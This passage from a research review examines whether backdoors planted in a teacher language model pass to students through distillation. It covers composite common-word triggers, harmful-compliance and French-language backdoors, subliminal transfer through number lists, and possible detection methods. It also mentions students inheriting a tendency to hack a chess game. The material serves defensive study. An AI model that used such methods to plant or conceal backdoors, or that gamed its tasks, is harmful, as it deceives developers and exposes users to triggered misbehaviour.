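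An attacker can prepare triggers for several datasets at once, but the results were uneven. When the triggers covered Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the student distilled on ShareGPT complied with 59.9% of harmful requests with a trigger and 6.4% of those without one. De Muri and colleagues give this result as their highest figure, "≈60% attack success". The Alpaca student's rate fell from 23.9% to 16.9%. Even after the attacker added mathematics, the French backdoor reached only 0.8% on mathematics prompts, so anticipating the right dataset does not guarantee transfer.

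The developer's training choices also affected the backdoor's strength. With the Alpaca trigger and Alpaca prompts, some settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, gave a stronger backdoor than full training. The strongest results were 48.2% harmful compliance with the trigger and 3.7% without, and 80.5% French with the trigger and 2.7% without, so the 23.9% and 62.8% in the table are not upper limits. These students scored only one or two points lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, than students trained with the usual settings.

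### Taking the trigger words out of the prompts

De Muri and colleagues varied how often the trigger words occurred, while keeping the teacher and target behaviour fixed, to test whether frequency matters.

They first distilled a student on only the Alpaca prompts that contained none of the three trigger words. They then added the remaining prompts back in stages, distilling a new student each time. The backdoor grew stronger as the share of prompts with at least one trigger word rose, both for harmful compliance and for French. The dataset also grew at each stage, but its size alone is unlikely to explain the stronger backdoor, since the earlier backdoors did not transfer even on all of Alpaca.

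A second version of the experiment returned the prompts in a different order, starting with those that had all three trigger words, then those with two, then those with one. Most of the increase came with the last group. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the group's size, since far more prompts contain one trigger word than two or three. The result supports the view that the 128 prompts with the full trigger contributed little, but it doesn't mean that a prompt with one trigger word carries more information than a prompt with two.

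They also compared triggers made of frequent words with ones made of words that never occurred in the distillation data. Transfer tended to increase with word frequency, especially for French, though no type of trigger was best on every dataset. Together with the ablation, this is good evidence that earlier backdoors failed to transfer in large part because their triggers used rare words.

The closest comparison among those backdoors is RLHF-p, whose student complied with only 2.0% of triggered harmful requests. The researchers used the same prompts to distill a Llama 2 teacher whose composite-trigger backdoor worked equally well. That student complied with 25.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 5.1% without it.

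A one-word trigger transferred poorly, even though the attacker had chosen it with Alpaca in mind and the student saw the complete trigger in many prompts. On the additive account, this is because a single word contributes only one push towards the target behaviour at test time, while three words contribute three. However, the researchers ran this test only for harmful compliance, which ordinary prompts cannot reveal. If a teacher instead switched to French whenever it saw one common word, the training data would contain thousands of French answers, so the student could easily learn the rule and the developer would almost certainly notice it.

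### Inherited rule or lost safety training

De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with three other pairs of models. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed the target behaviour with and without the trigger.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, teacher | Harmful, student | French, teacher | French, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 98.4 / 4.3 | 63.3 / 45.3 | 82.9 / 2.8 | 49.7 / 1.7 |
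| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 96.3 / 3.1 | 25.3 / 5.1 | 89.8 / 4.1 | 62.8 / 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 98.1 / 4.0 | 20.7 / 21.1 | 89.8 / 4.1 | 68.6 / 3.3 |

The Qwen student has the highest rate of triggered harmful compliance in the table, but it also complied with 45.3% of harmful requests that had no trigger, so most of its harmful behaviour did not depend on the trigger. The trigger added 18 percentage points, or about 54 responses out of 300, which is too many to attribute to chance. The student may have inherited a weak version of the backdoor and also lost much of its safety training.

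For the Mistral student, the trigger made no difference, so there is no sign that the harmful-compliance rule reached it at all.

It is unclear why these two students became so compliant. Their teachers refused almost all harmful requests without the trigger, so the students were not copying what the teachers would have done. Distillation itself may have weakened their refusals, but the researchers report no students of clean Qwen or Llama 2 teachers for comparison. Training settings can have a similar effect. When the Llama 3 student trained at the lowest learning rate tested, it complied with 31.6% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with about 2% at the usual rate. The teacher and prompts were the same, so a high false trigger rate is weak evidence about the backdoor.

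After distillation on Alpaca, Llama 3 students of a clean teacher complied with 10% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, while the student of the backdoored teacher complied with only 1.9%. The attacker had also trained the backdoored teacher to refuse harmful requests when the trigger was absent, and the student apparently learned some of this behavior. A developer who tested only without the trigger would have judged the backdoored teacher's student to be safer.

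All the harmful-compliance experiments lack a control in which the clean teacher's students receive requests containing the trigger words. Three stray words make a request harder to parse, and a student with weakened safety training might refuse garbled requests less often even if its teacher had no backdoor. This could account for some of the smaller increases in compliance, though probably not for the 22-point increase in the Llama 3 student.

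The French results are easier to interpret because students of a clean teacher never answered in French in these tests, and three ordinary English words should not make them start. All four pairs of models show a large difference between triggered and untriggered messages. The papers' tables give exactly 62.8% and 1.9% for both the Llama 2 and the Llama 3 student, which needs checking. Other results for the Llama 3 student at the same settings are between 63.8% and 64.2%, so 62.8% is credible for that model. The identical Llama 2 figures may be a coincidence or a copying error.

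The French backdoor even transferred from Llama 2 to Mistral, with 68.6% against 3.3%. The two models have different developers and base models, so this kind of transfer does not depend on the shared starting weights that subliminal learning usually requires. The association between the trigger words and French has a meaning that any language model can represent.

De Muri and colleagues chose French as a hard test because its tokens rarely occur in English training data. But French may be the easier behaviour to pass on in one respect, because the teacher can raise the probability of French on every prompt that contains a trigger word.

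### Triggers fitted to a simulated student

Attacks on classifiers had already shown that a backdoor can survive distillation if the attacker plans for it. In *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (Ge et al., 2021), the attacker trains a simulated student alongside the teacher. This student learns from the teacher as the developer's real student will, and the attacker adjusts an image pattern until it triggers the backdoor in both models. The attacker knows the exact dataset the developer will use, and the real student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

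Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, adapted the method to text. Their models assign labels, such as whether a review is positive, instead of writing answers. They again used a simulated student to guide the search, this time for trigger words. They report that more than 80% of the backdoor's effect transfers across five tasks. They assume that the developer uses the same dataset and general type of model as the attacker.

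In a third attack, SCAR, the teacher appears clean even when tested with the correct trigger. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to classify triggered images correctly while passing the backdoor to a simulated student. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their main teacher put only 1.5% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class. Students trained to match its output probabilities put 86% to 99.9% there, depending on their architecture. On a 50-class set of larger photographs, the teacher's rate was 2.1% and the students' ranged from 53% to 92% across three distillation methods.

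These results may not show that a rule passed from teacher to student. Some image patterns, called universal adversarial perturbations, cause errors even in many classifiers that nobody has tampered with. *BackWeak* argues that the patterns used by Ge and colleagues and by SCAR resemble such perturbations, and that this explains much of their success. In that case the student would misclassify images containing the pattern even if it had learned from a clean teacher.

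SCAR's design partly supports this objection. Its first step fits the pattern to mislead both a clean teacher and a student distilled from it. The attacker then trains the actual teacher to resist the pattern. An ordinary student could therefore remain vulnerable because nobody had trained it to resist. The attack needed the fitted pattern. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a plain white square, the attack's success rates on students fell to between 1% and 2%. Keeping the pattern but leaving out the simulated student weakened the attack, though it still succeeded 31% to 83% of the time on students that matched the teacher's output probabilities.

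The natural control is to show the same pattern to students of a clean teacher. Chen and colleagues list a success rate of exactly 0% for all their untampered models. A pattern fitted to mislead such models would probably succeed at least occasionally, so they may have tested these models without the pattern. Cheng and colleagues' optimised trigger words may also mislead clean models, since they describe the words as having "adversarial characteristics". The French composite trigger doesn't have this problem, because its words don't tend to make a clean model write French.

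*BackWeak* tries to avoid the problem by requiring a trigger that has almost no effect on a clean model. It also assumes that the attacker can access only images similar to the developer's, not the developer's own. The paper suggests that the attack works because gentle fine-tuning ties the backdoor to the teacher's ordinary classifications, so the teacher's answers on clean images still carry a slight bias that the student can inherit. The composite trigger relies on the same principle but uses common words instead of common image features.

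The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know about the developer's data and in what the student receives.

| Work | Models | Attacker's knowledge of the data | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Image classifiers | The exact dataset | Class probabilities |
| Cheng and colleagues | Text classifiers | The same dataset | Class probabilities |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifiers | No special knowledge, though the main tests use one benchmark for both sides | Class probabilities, internal features or relations between examples |
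| *BackWeak* | Image classifiers | Similar data, but not the same images | Class probabilities |
| De Muri and colleagues | Chat models | The likely dataset, or one with enough words in common | Token probabilities |

### Whether text alone would be enough

None of these attacks has been shown to work from sampled text alone. In all of them, the student receives the teacher's probabilities or, in some of the SCAR experiments, its internal features. For a classifier, the equivalent of text-only distillation would be training only on the teacher's chosen labels. De Muri and colleagues say their threat model requires access to at least the teacher's logits.

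The backdoor did not transfer in the only direct test of a composite trigger. Mansurov and colleagues trained students only on their teachers' text, and the students refused at most 3% of triggered prompts. But each student was trained on just 3,000 answers, and a larger set might contain more traces of the backdoor.

The French teacher may have left visible traces of its backdoor in the sampled answers, although De Muri and colleagues argue that the full trigger is too rare for the backdoor to show there. Without the trigger, this teacher answered 4.4% of real user messages in French, compared with 0.2% for the model before the attack. At the same rate, its 52,000 Alpaca answers would include about 2,300 in French. The researchers do not report the actual number, which could be quite different because Alpaca's instructions are not typical user messages.

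If many answers were in French, mainly on prompts with trigger words, a student could learn the association from the text itself. A developer who read a few hundred answers would probably notice the French ones and could remove them with a simple language filter. An attacker could weaken the single-word cues to avoid this, but the text would then carry less of the backdoor. Researchers could test whether the French backdoor needs the probabilities by training students on just the text of the same Alpaca answers, once with the French ones and once without.

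## Backdoor signals in ordinary teacher answers

Even if a developer keeps every trigger out of the prompts and deletes every answer that shows the target behaviour, the remaining text may still pass on the teacher's traits through subliminal learning. Most research on this effect concerns simple preferences. A backdoor is a harder case because the student has to learn both a behaviour and the condition that triggers it.

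### Preferences passed through lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher to love a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the animal instruction, and ask it for its favourite animal.

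After training, the student often names the teacher's preferred animal more than it did before. In Nief and colleagues' version of the experiment, a Qwen2.5 model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. They then trained it on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that preferred wolves. With the default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the rate rose to 50.4% at the best training setting. With a different system prompt in both training and testing, it reached 97.9%.

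In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) also passed on animal preferences through other kinds of data, including lists of colours and summaries of news stories. The strength of the effect is hard to predict. When students trained on the news summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

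The trait usually passes only when teacher and student share a base model. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this with a skill instead of a preference. They taught a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student from the same base model, trained only on the text of those answers, improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting. A comparison student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. A student from another family, Nemotron, gained nothing from the letter-counting teacher's answers, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task.

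This experiment is close to ordinary text-only distillation, and 11,000 answers were enough. But the student could already count letters to some extent, and strengthening an ability is probably easier than creating a new rule. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of data poisoning that passes between model families and can plant behaviour that depends on a trigger.

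### What the theorem proves

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. For the theorem to apply, the student must start from the weights the teacher had before it acquired the trait.

A short derivation shows why. It follows the algebra in Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, extended from the special case they study to a model's weights in general. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher. At each position in the teacher's answers, this change shifts the logits by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each logit responds to each weight. The first step of logit distillation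 moves the student's weights in the direction

$$F\Delta, \qquad F = \text{average of } J^{\top}\bigl(\mathrm{Diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\bigr)J$$

where $p$ contains the starting model's next-token probabilities and the average runs over all positions in the data. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^{\top}F\Delta = \text{average of } \mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p}\bigl[(J\Delta)_v\bigr] \ge 0$$

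A variance cannot be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's change did not alter any of the probabilities on these prompts. Text-only distillation gives the same step on average, plus noise from the random sampling of the teacher's tokens.

The theorem guarantees that the student moves closer to the teacher overall, but not in every respect. For example, a model might have only two weights, one controlling the length of its answers and the other its response to the trigger. The student starts at (0, 0) and the teacher is at (1, 1). If the second weight has no effect on trigger-free prompts, training on those prompts moves the student to (1, 0). Its distance from the teacher falls from 1.41 to 1, consistent with the theorem, but its response to the trigger is unchanged. The theorem also covers only a single small step,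 and it does not establish whether a behaviour that does transfer will still depend on its trigger.

### Why text needs so much more data

In a real model, the weights behind a backdoor probably affect ordinary answers slightly. Suppose the second weight in the example influences them with a sensitivity of 0.001, compared with 1 for the first. In Chen and colleagues' simplified account, a student that learns from probabilities acquires the fraction

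$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of the teacher's change in a weight with sensitivity $\lambda$ after $k$ steps of size $\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, the student copies practically all of the first change within 100 steps but only 1% of the second. After 10,000 steps it has 63% of the second.

Text-only training also amplifies sampling noise in the weights that matter least for ordinary answers. With long enough training, the variance of the error in a weight approaches $1/(N\lambda)$, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the data. To reach a typical error of 0.1, a tenth of the teacher's change, the student needs 100 tokens for the first weight and 100,000 for the second. A weak trace may therefore be present in every answer and still take a very large dataset to learn.

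Chen and colleagues tested this account on steering vectors. A steering vector is a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. They used one to make a teacher favour an animal, and trained a student only to recover the vector from lists of numbers the teacher generated. A few hundred lists were enough to recover it almost exactly when the student had the teacher's probabilities, but with text alone the student remained well short of the teacher's vector even after tens of thousands of lists.

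The text-only student also got worse if it trained for too long. With 500 lists, its error was lowest after 100 updates and then grew. With 8,000 lists, the error kept falling until update 880. Sampling new answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts. A developer who collects many answers to each prompt therefore also strengthens the hidden signal. These experiments did not include a backdoor, and recovering one vector is much simpler than fine-tuning a model.

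### A French backdoor in lists of numbers

Dubiński and colleagues provide the best evidence that a backdoor can pass through unrelated data. They trained three Qwen3.5 teachers with 9 billion parameters to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. The training data included equal numbers of prompts with women's and men's names, so the teachers could not just react to any name. On average, the teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with a woman's name they had seen in training, 95.1% of prompts with a woman's name they had not seen, and 0.0% of other prompts.

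Each teacher then continued 200,000 lists of numbers. The researchers discarded answers identical to the untouched model's. They ranked the rest by how much more probable they were under the teacher than under the untouched model, and kept the top half, about 90,000 lists. The students started from the teachers' base model and learned to match the teachers' probabilities, but only for the 29 tokens that can occur in such lists.

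The students therefore never saw a name, a French word or even the probability of a French word. They had no signal comparable to the raised probability of a refusal, which could explain part of the transfer in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that each student, including a fourth that learned from text alone, answered in French. The researchers tested every student on 400 questions per condition.

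| Student | Women's names from training | New women's names | New prompt wording | Men's names or no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, first | 15.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Probabilities, second | 16.8 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Probabilities, third | 38.8 | 36.8 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| Text only, at the end of training | 8.5 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

The students inherited a weaker backdoor than their teachers had, but the same condition still triggered it. With men's names as the control strings, the first three students had an average selectivity of 0.235. They responded to new names nearly as often as to names from the teachers' training, so they had learned to respond to a kind of name rather than to particular names. However, the three students differed widely, so their average is a poor predictor of how a fourth would behave.

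Dubiński and colleagues report no results for students of a clean teacher in this experiment. That control matters less here than in studies of refusal, because training on ordinary number lists is very unlikely to make a model answer in French for women's names and not for men's. They did include such controls in their experiment on passing on a tendency to cheat at chess. Students of a cheating teacher tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the untouched model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without that tendency.

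Several choices helped the French backdoor transfer. The selection step kept the lists that differed most from the untouched model's, which a developer would have no reason to do. The researchers also trained the students with LoRA, and the result depended heavily on where they placed its added weights. The students in the table's first three rows had these weights only in the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another. When both teacher and student had the added weights in all layers and the other settings stayed the same, students answered in French at most 1.0% of the time.

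The kind of trigger may also have helped the backdoor transfer. The base model could already recognize women's names and answer in French, so the student only had to learn to connect the two. A meaningless two-letter string doesn't match any concept the model already has. Mansurov and colleagues found little transfer of refusal backdoors through number lists, although they used only 3,000 lists per student.

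#### The same backdoor through text

Dubiński and colleagues increased the text-only student's dataset to 4.5 million number lists, nearly 90 times the size of Alpaca. French answers first appeared after about 3.4 million examples. The rate of French answers to questions with women's names from training reached 17.0% two checkpoints before the end, then fell to 8.5%, or 34 of 400 questions. The final figure is the fairer summary because the highest rate in a fluctuating run is partly luck.

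The experiment shows that a backdoor can pass through sampled text that contains neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. It used one student, though, so 3.4 million is not a reliable threshold. Students trained with other settings learned at very different speeds. Some gave no French answers, and only their probabilities showed that they had begun to learn the rule.

A developer with 3,000 or 52,000 answers has far less data than this, although an ordinary answer is longer than a list of ten numbers and may carry more of the signal. A developer with millions of answers is less protected, as the earlier limit on transfer through sampled text would suggest. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accuses three laboratories of collecting would be enough by this measure, but they presumably did not start from Claude's base model.

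### A behaviour that passed without its trigger

In a forum post, two researchers described a smaller, informal experiment with a different outcome. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 teacher to talk about owls when a prompt began with the word "mango". The teacher then answered ordinary instructions without that word. The researchers removed answers that mentioned mangoes, owls or related words such as "nocturnal", and trained four students on the remaining answers. They also trained two comparison students on answers from the original Llama model.

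They then asked each student for its favourite animal. The backdoored teacher's students named owls more often than the comparison students, whether or not the prompt began with "mango". Adding "mango" seemed to lower how often they named owls. Eight other words and strings used in its place also moved the rate up or down, and "coconut" lowered it sharply. The students had apparently acquired a liking for owls but not the rule that tied it to the trigger.

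The teacher's visible mistakes could explain this result. The filter removed 3–5% of the backdoored teacher's answers and only 1–2% of the untouched model's, and several of the removed answers discussed owls as if the trigger had been present. The filter catches only listed words, so some remaining answers may have hinted at owls in other terms. The researchers think this unlikely but acknowledge that the teacher may have hidden its backdoor poorly. They did not report how often the teacher named owls without the trigger. If it did so often, the students may have inherited an ordinary preference for owls.

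The researchers suggest using this kind of leak to detect backdoors. A tester who does not know the trigger would train a student on the suspect model's answers and check whether the student behaves unusually even without the trigger. This test would have missed the backdoor in the French experiment, because the students never answered in French unless a prompt contained a woman's name. It might work for a teacher that often shows the backdoor behaviour without the trigger, but then reading the teacher's answers would be easier. In the owl experiment, the answers that the filter removed had already revealed the backdoor.

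### What carries the signal

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how text can carry a trait unrelated to its content. They developed these explanations mostly for models' preferences for particular animals, and each has different implications for a rule with a trigger.

#### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to a small share of the tokens in the data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes these divergence tokens as positions where teachers with different biases would predict different next tokens. For example, after "412, 5", a teacher that favours cats might continue with 3 and one that favours owls with 7. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappears when training ignores these tokens.

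The tokens that matter for a backdoor are those on which the backdoored teacher and a clean one would differ. A well-hidden backdoor should produce few of these tokens on prompts without the trigger, and should therefore transfer poorly. The French backdoor needed a large amount of text to transfer, which fits this explanation. The selection step in the experiment with probabilities probably favoured lists with many such tokens, which may be one reason 90,000 lists were enough.

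Researchers can use divergence tokens to locate the signal, but not to tell what the student will learn from it. After training on the same digits, one student might answer in French whenever it sees a woman's name, while another might use French more often in general. Researchers could test whether these tokens matter for backdoors by repeating the French experiment with the tokens left out of the loss.

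#### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a steering vector. They measured the average shift in a teacher's activations when it is instructed to love an animal. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its number lists, students acquired almost none of the preference. The students' activations moved in a similar direction during training, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the preference.

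This account explains why some traits fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally acquired the preferences that a steering vector could produce most strongly. The account also helps explain the need for a shared base model. A vector that represents an animal also changes which numbers the model writes, but those changes differ between models. Steering an OLMo model towards an animal made it worse at predicting the number lists of a Qwen teacher with the same preference.

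The same vector acts on every prompt, but it can still produce conditional behaviour, unlike in the owl experiment, where the student showed the behaviour all the time. This is possible because later parts of the model do not simply add up their inputs. Suppose a later unit switches the answer to French only when its total input exceeds 1.5. A woman's name contributes 1 and the vector contributes 1. Neither is enough alone, but together they reach 2, so a model with the vector answers in French only when the name is present.

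Dubiński and colleagues' text-only experiment shows that this can happen. The teacher's backdoor came from a single steering vector added at the last token of every prompt, and the student used French only for women's names. The steering account therefore allows both outcomes but does not predict which one a given backdoor will produce.

A single vector doesn't seem to explain everything students can learn. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their best student. On texts where the letter occurred more often than in any training example, the vector scored 0.0% and the student 11.1%. A complex backdoor might likewise need more than one vector.

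#### Dependence on LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions the added weights can change each layer in. Preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and did not transfer when the researchers trained every weight. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained every weight.

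If the same is true of backdoors, a developer who trains the whole student faces little risk from this route. The French results fit this, since Dubiński and colleagues suggest that transfer tends to weaken as the number of trainable weights increases. But these experiments cannot rule out that full training only needs more data for transfer to occur. Lawrence Feng disputes part of the claim in a post that Chen and colleagues cite, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026).

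Backdoors with composite triggers do not depend on LoRA in this way. De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor passed to students under full training, probably because common trigger words directly raised the probability of French. A developer who uses the teacher's probabilities would therefore still be exposed to that attack without LoRA.

Nief and colleagues also found that a student's behavior can depend on a condition that its teacher's did not. The wolf student trained with the default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, and in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. The effect depended largely on the model's processing of the word "Qwen" in the prompt. An inherited backdoor might likewise need both its original trigger and the system prompt from the student's training, so a tester who used a different system prompt could miss it.

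#### Non-semantic distillation

Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the numbers have no meaningful connection with the trait. In their view, the teacher's preference affects which numbers it chooses through accidental links in its weights. A student with the same weights has the same links, so learning to reproduce the numbers pushes it towards the preference.

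They tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model, whereas the noise should have weakened a signal that depended on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. The result supports their explanation, but they did not try giving teacher and student different noise, which should weaken the effect if it depends on accidental links that the two models share.

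On this view, the weight changes that implement a trigger could leave traces in unrelated text if they have some effect when the trigger is absent. The student would need the same starting weights as the teacher to learn from these traces, and nobody could recognise the backdoor by reading the data.

Hadley and Gultepe also disagree with the steering account in one respect, because they found that students learned a steering vector when the teacher's preference came from one, but not when it came from an instruction. Blank and colleagues did find such a vector in students of instructed teachers. The two groups used different models and measured the vectors differently, so both results may hold. Backdoors usually come from fine-tuning. For fine-tuned teachers, Blank and colleagues report that a single vector accounts for most of a transferred preference, but they did not test a conditional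 rule.

### Looking for hidden signals

Ideally, a developer would find the signal before training the student. Hadley and Gultepe ran the untouched model on number lists from teachers with different preferences and computed how training on each dataset would push its activations. For teachers with steering vectors, the average push pointed partly towards the teacher's preferred animal. This was clear in Gemma and weaker in Llama, and the method found nothing when the teachers' preferences came from instructions. The method also relied on comparison with a set of known animal vectors, and a developer looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have such a set.

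Egan and colleagues offer a method that does not require knowing the trait. The tester has the suspect teacher produce datasets for several different tasks and fine-tunes the same base model separately on each. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights from dataset $j$. The average change $\bar\Delta$ contains the hidden trait, but also the skills that the tasks have in common. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear about equally in every $\Delta_j$, whereas the skills vary from task to task. The method therefore gives less weight to directions that vary:

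$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Here $S$ is the covariance of the changes across datasets, and $\hat u$ is the estimated direction of the trait.

Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They computed the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on a tenth task. This eliminated the preference with almost no loss of performance on that task. When they subtracted five to eight times as much of the direction as the student had gained, the animal reappeared in its answers, even to unrelated questions. A tester could therefore discover the trait without guessing it first.

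The paper leaves conditional traits such as backdoors to future work. Its method always returns the most consistent direction, which might represent only a habit such as writing short answers. If the direction did contain a backdoor, exaggerating the direction would also have to weaken the backdoor's condition. Otherwise the tester would still need the trigger to see the target behaviour.

The amount of data could be another obstacle. If a text-only student needs about 3.4 million examples before a backdoor shows, the teacher would have to produce 34 million answers for ten datasets of that size. The rule might be detectable in the student's weights before it shows in the student's answers, but nobody has tested this.

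## How the choice of test changes the verdict

Studies that look alike can reach opposite conclusions about whether a rare trigger passes to a student. De Muri and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for trigger-free prompts. The student gave harmful answers to 0.7% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, a made-up word, which was a lower rate than without it. Sumit and colleagues also trained students partly on probabilities. When no training prompt contained the trigger, these students refused prompts with the trigger about as rarely as prompts with control strings. Yet one student trained by Mansurov and colleagues refused 41.5% of prompts containing the same made-up word that De Muri and colleagues used.

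### Three experiments with a rare trigger

De Muri and colleagues took their teacher from a public collection. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes planting the teacher's backdoor with 400 harmful requests that contained the trigger and 400 that did not. The table compares De Muri and colleagues' experiment with the other two.

| | De Muri and colleagues | Sumit and colleagues | Mansurov and colleagues |
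|---|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Compliance with harmful requests | A fixed refusal | A fixed refusal |
| Poisoned share of the teacher's examples | 50% of 800 | 10% of 2,000 | 50% of 1,000 |
| Teacher's attack success rate | 23% | 96–100% | 98–100% |
| Student's loss | Probabilities | Half text, half probabilities | Probabilities |
| Distillation prompts | 52,000 (Alpaca) | 3,000 (Dolly) | 3,000 (Dolly) |
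| Student | 7 billion parameters, same base as teacher | 0.5 or 1 billion, different base | Two per family, the larger with the same base as its teacher |
| Scoring | Judge model, only the most harmful answers | Exact opening words | Judge model, any explicit refusal |
| Training runs | Three | Three | One |

De Muri and Mansurov both used a poisoning share of one half and a judge model rather than exact matching, so neither the share nor the scoring method can explain why they disagree. De Muri and colleagues had 17 times as many prompts, which should have made transfer easier. The target behaviour is a more likely reason, since a teacher can show a refusal backdoor on any ordinary prompt but a compliance backdoor only on harmful ones. The teacher's low success rate may also have mattered, though the much stronger RLHF-p backdoor failed to transfer too.

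Sumit and Mansurov used the same kind of target behaviour and the same number of prompts, so neither factor explains their disagreement. Mansurov and colleagues' teachers were trained on five times the share of poisoned examples that Sumit's were, which may have made them more likely to refuse in general. Sharing a base model with the teacher may also have helped the backdoor pass to students, but it wasn't essential, because Mansurov and colleagues' two smaller students had different bases from their teachers and still refused 11% and 17% of prompts with the made-up word.

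The difference in loss could have either helped or hindered the backdoor's transfer. Sumit and colleagues gave the probabilities only half the weight, but they also compared teacher and student at a temperature of 2, which flattens a distribution by replacing each probability with its square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a teacher gives three possible openings probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, the last one rises to about 0.022. The increase would be smaller in a real vocabulary, where many other unlikely tokens rise too, but the higher temperature should still have made a faint tendency to refuse easier for the student to learn.

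No study has varied these differences one at a time. The scoring is the cheapest to examine, because it requires no new training.

### Exact wording and judged refusals

Mansurov and colleagues first scored their models by exact matching, which counts an answer only if it contains the planted refusal word for word. Every distilled student scored 0.0%, with every trigger and both kinds of distillation. The judge model scored one of the same students at 85.5%, because the students were refusing in different words.

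This is expected of a student that has never seen the planted sentence, because a single different word makes the match fail. Even for the student and prompt most likely to produce the sentence, the typical probability of each token was about 66%, which made the probability of the whole 22-token sentence roughly one in 8,000. Ignoring case and punctuation did not help. Searching for a phrase such as "I'm sorry" missed some refusals and counted some answers that were not refusals.

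Sumit and colleagues count only the exact wording of the planted refusal, arguing that a paraphrase is a different behaviour from the one the attacker planted. Their rule works well in their main experiments, where students trained on 150 copies of the refusal and learned to repeat it. It is much less suitable for students trained without triggered prompts, which saw few or no copies. One common paraphrase in Mansurov and colleagues' data was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that request." Sumit and colleagues' planted refusal ends at "that", so this answer would not count under their rule because of one extra word.

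They repeated their analysis with a looser match that ignored case, spacing and final punctuation, and the results hardly changed. But they report this check only for students that had seen triggered prompts. Their null result therefore shows that the exact refusal did not transfer, but not whether a paraphrased one did.

A judge model can recognise paraphrases, but it also makes errors. Mansurov and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to label each answer as a refusal or not. Wrong, evasive or meaningless answers counted as refusals only if they explicitly declined the request. On the teachers, which repeated the planted sentence, the judge's results were within one percentage point of those from exact matching. The researchers also checked 50 randomly chosen labels by hand and agreed with 49.

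With a sample of 50, the judge's true agreement with people could be anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. Mansurov and colleagues also don't say how many of the 50 were paraphrased refusals, which are harder to judge than the teachers' fixed sentence. If a judge wrongly labels a share $b$ of ordinary answers as refusals and recognises a share $a$ of real ones, a true refusal rate of $r$ appears as

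$$r_{\text{judged}} = a\,r + b\,(1-r)$$

With $a = 0.98$ and $b = 0.02$, a true rate of zero appears as 2%, and a true rate of 40% appears as 40.4%. Errors of this size would hardly affect the high rates in the students trained on probabilities, but they could account for all of the refusals by text-only students, whose refusal rate averaged 1.72%.

The judge's verdict also doesn't show why a model refused. The students that called the trigger a typing error may have become more likely to refuse malformed prompts in general. Others replied that they did not understand the question, especially when the composite trigger had made it ungrammatical. Mansurov and colleagues attribute all these refusals to the trigger because the untampered models answered the same prompts, but three other misplaced words might have caused refusals just as often.

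#### One answer or several

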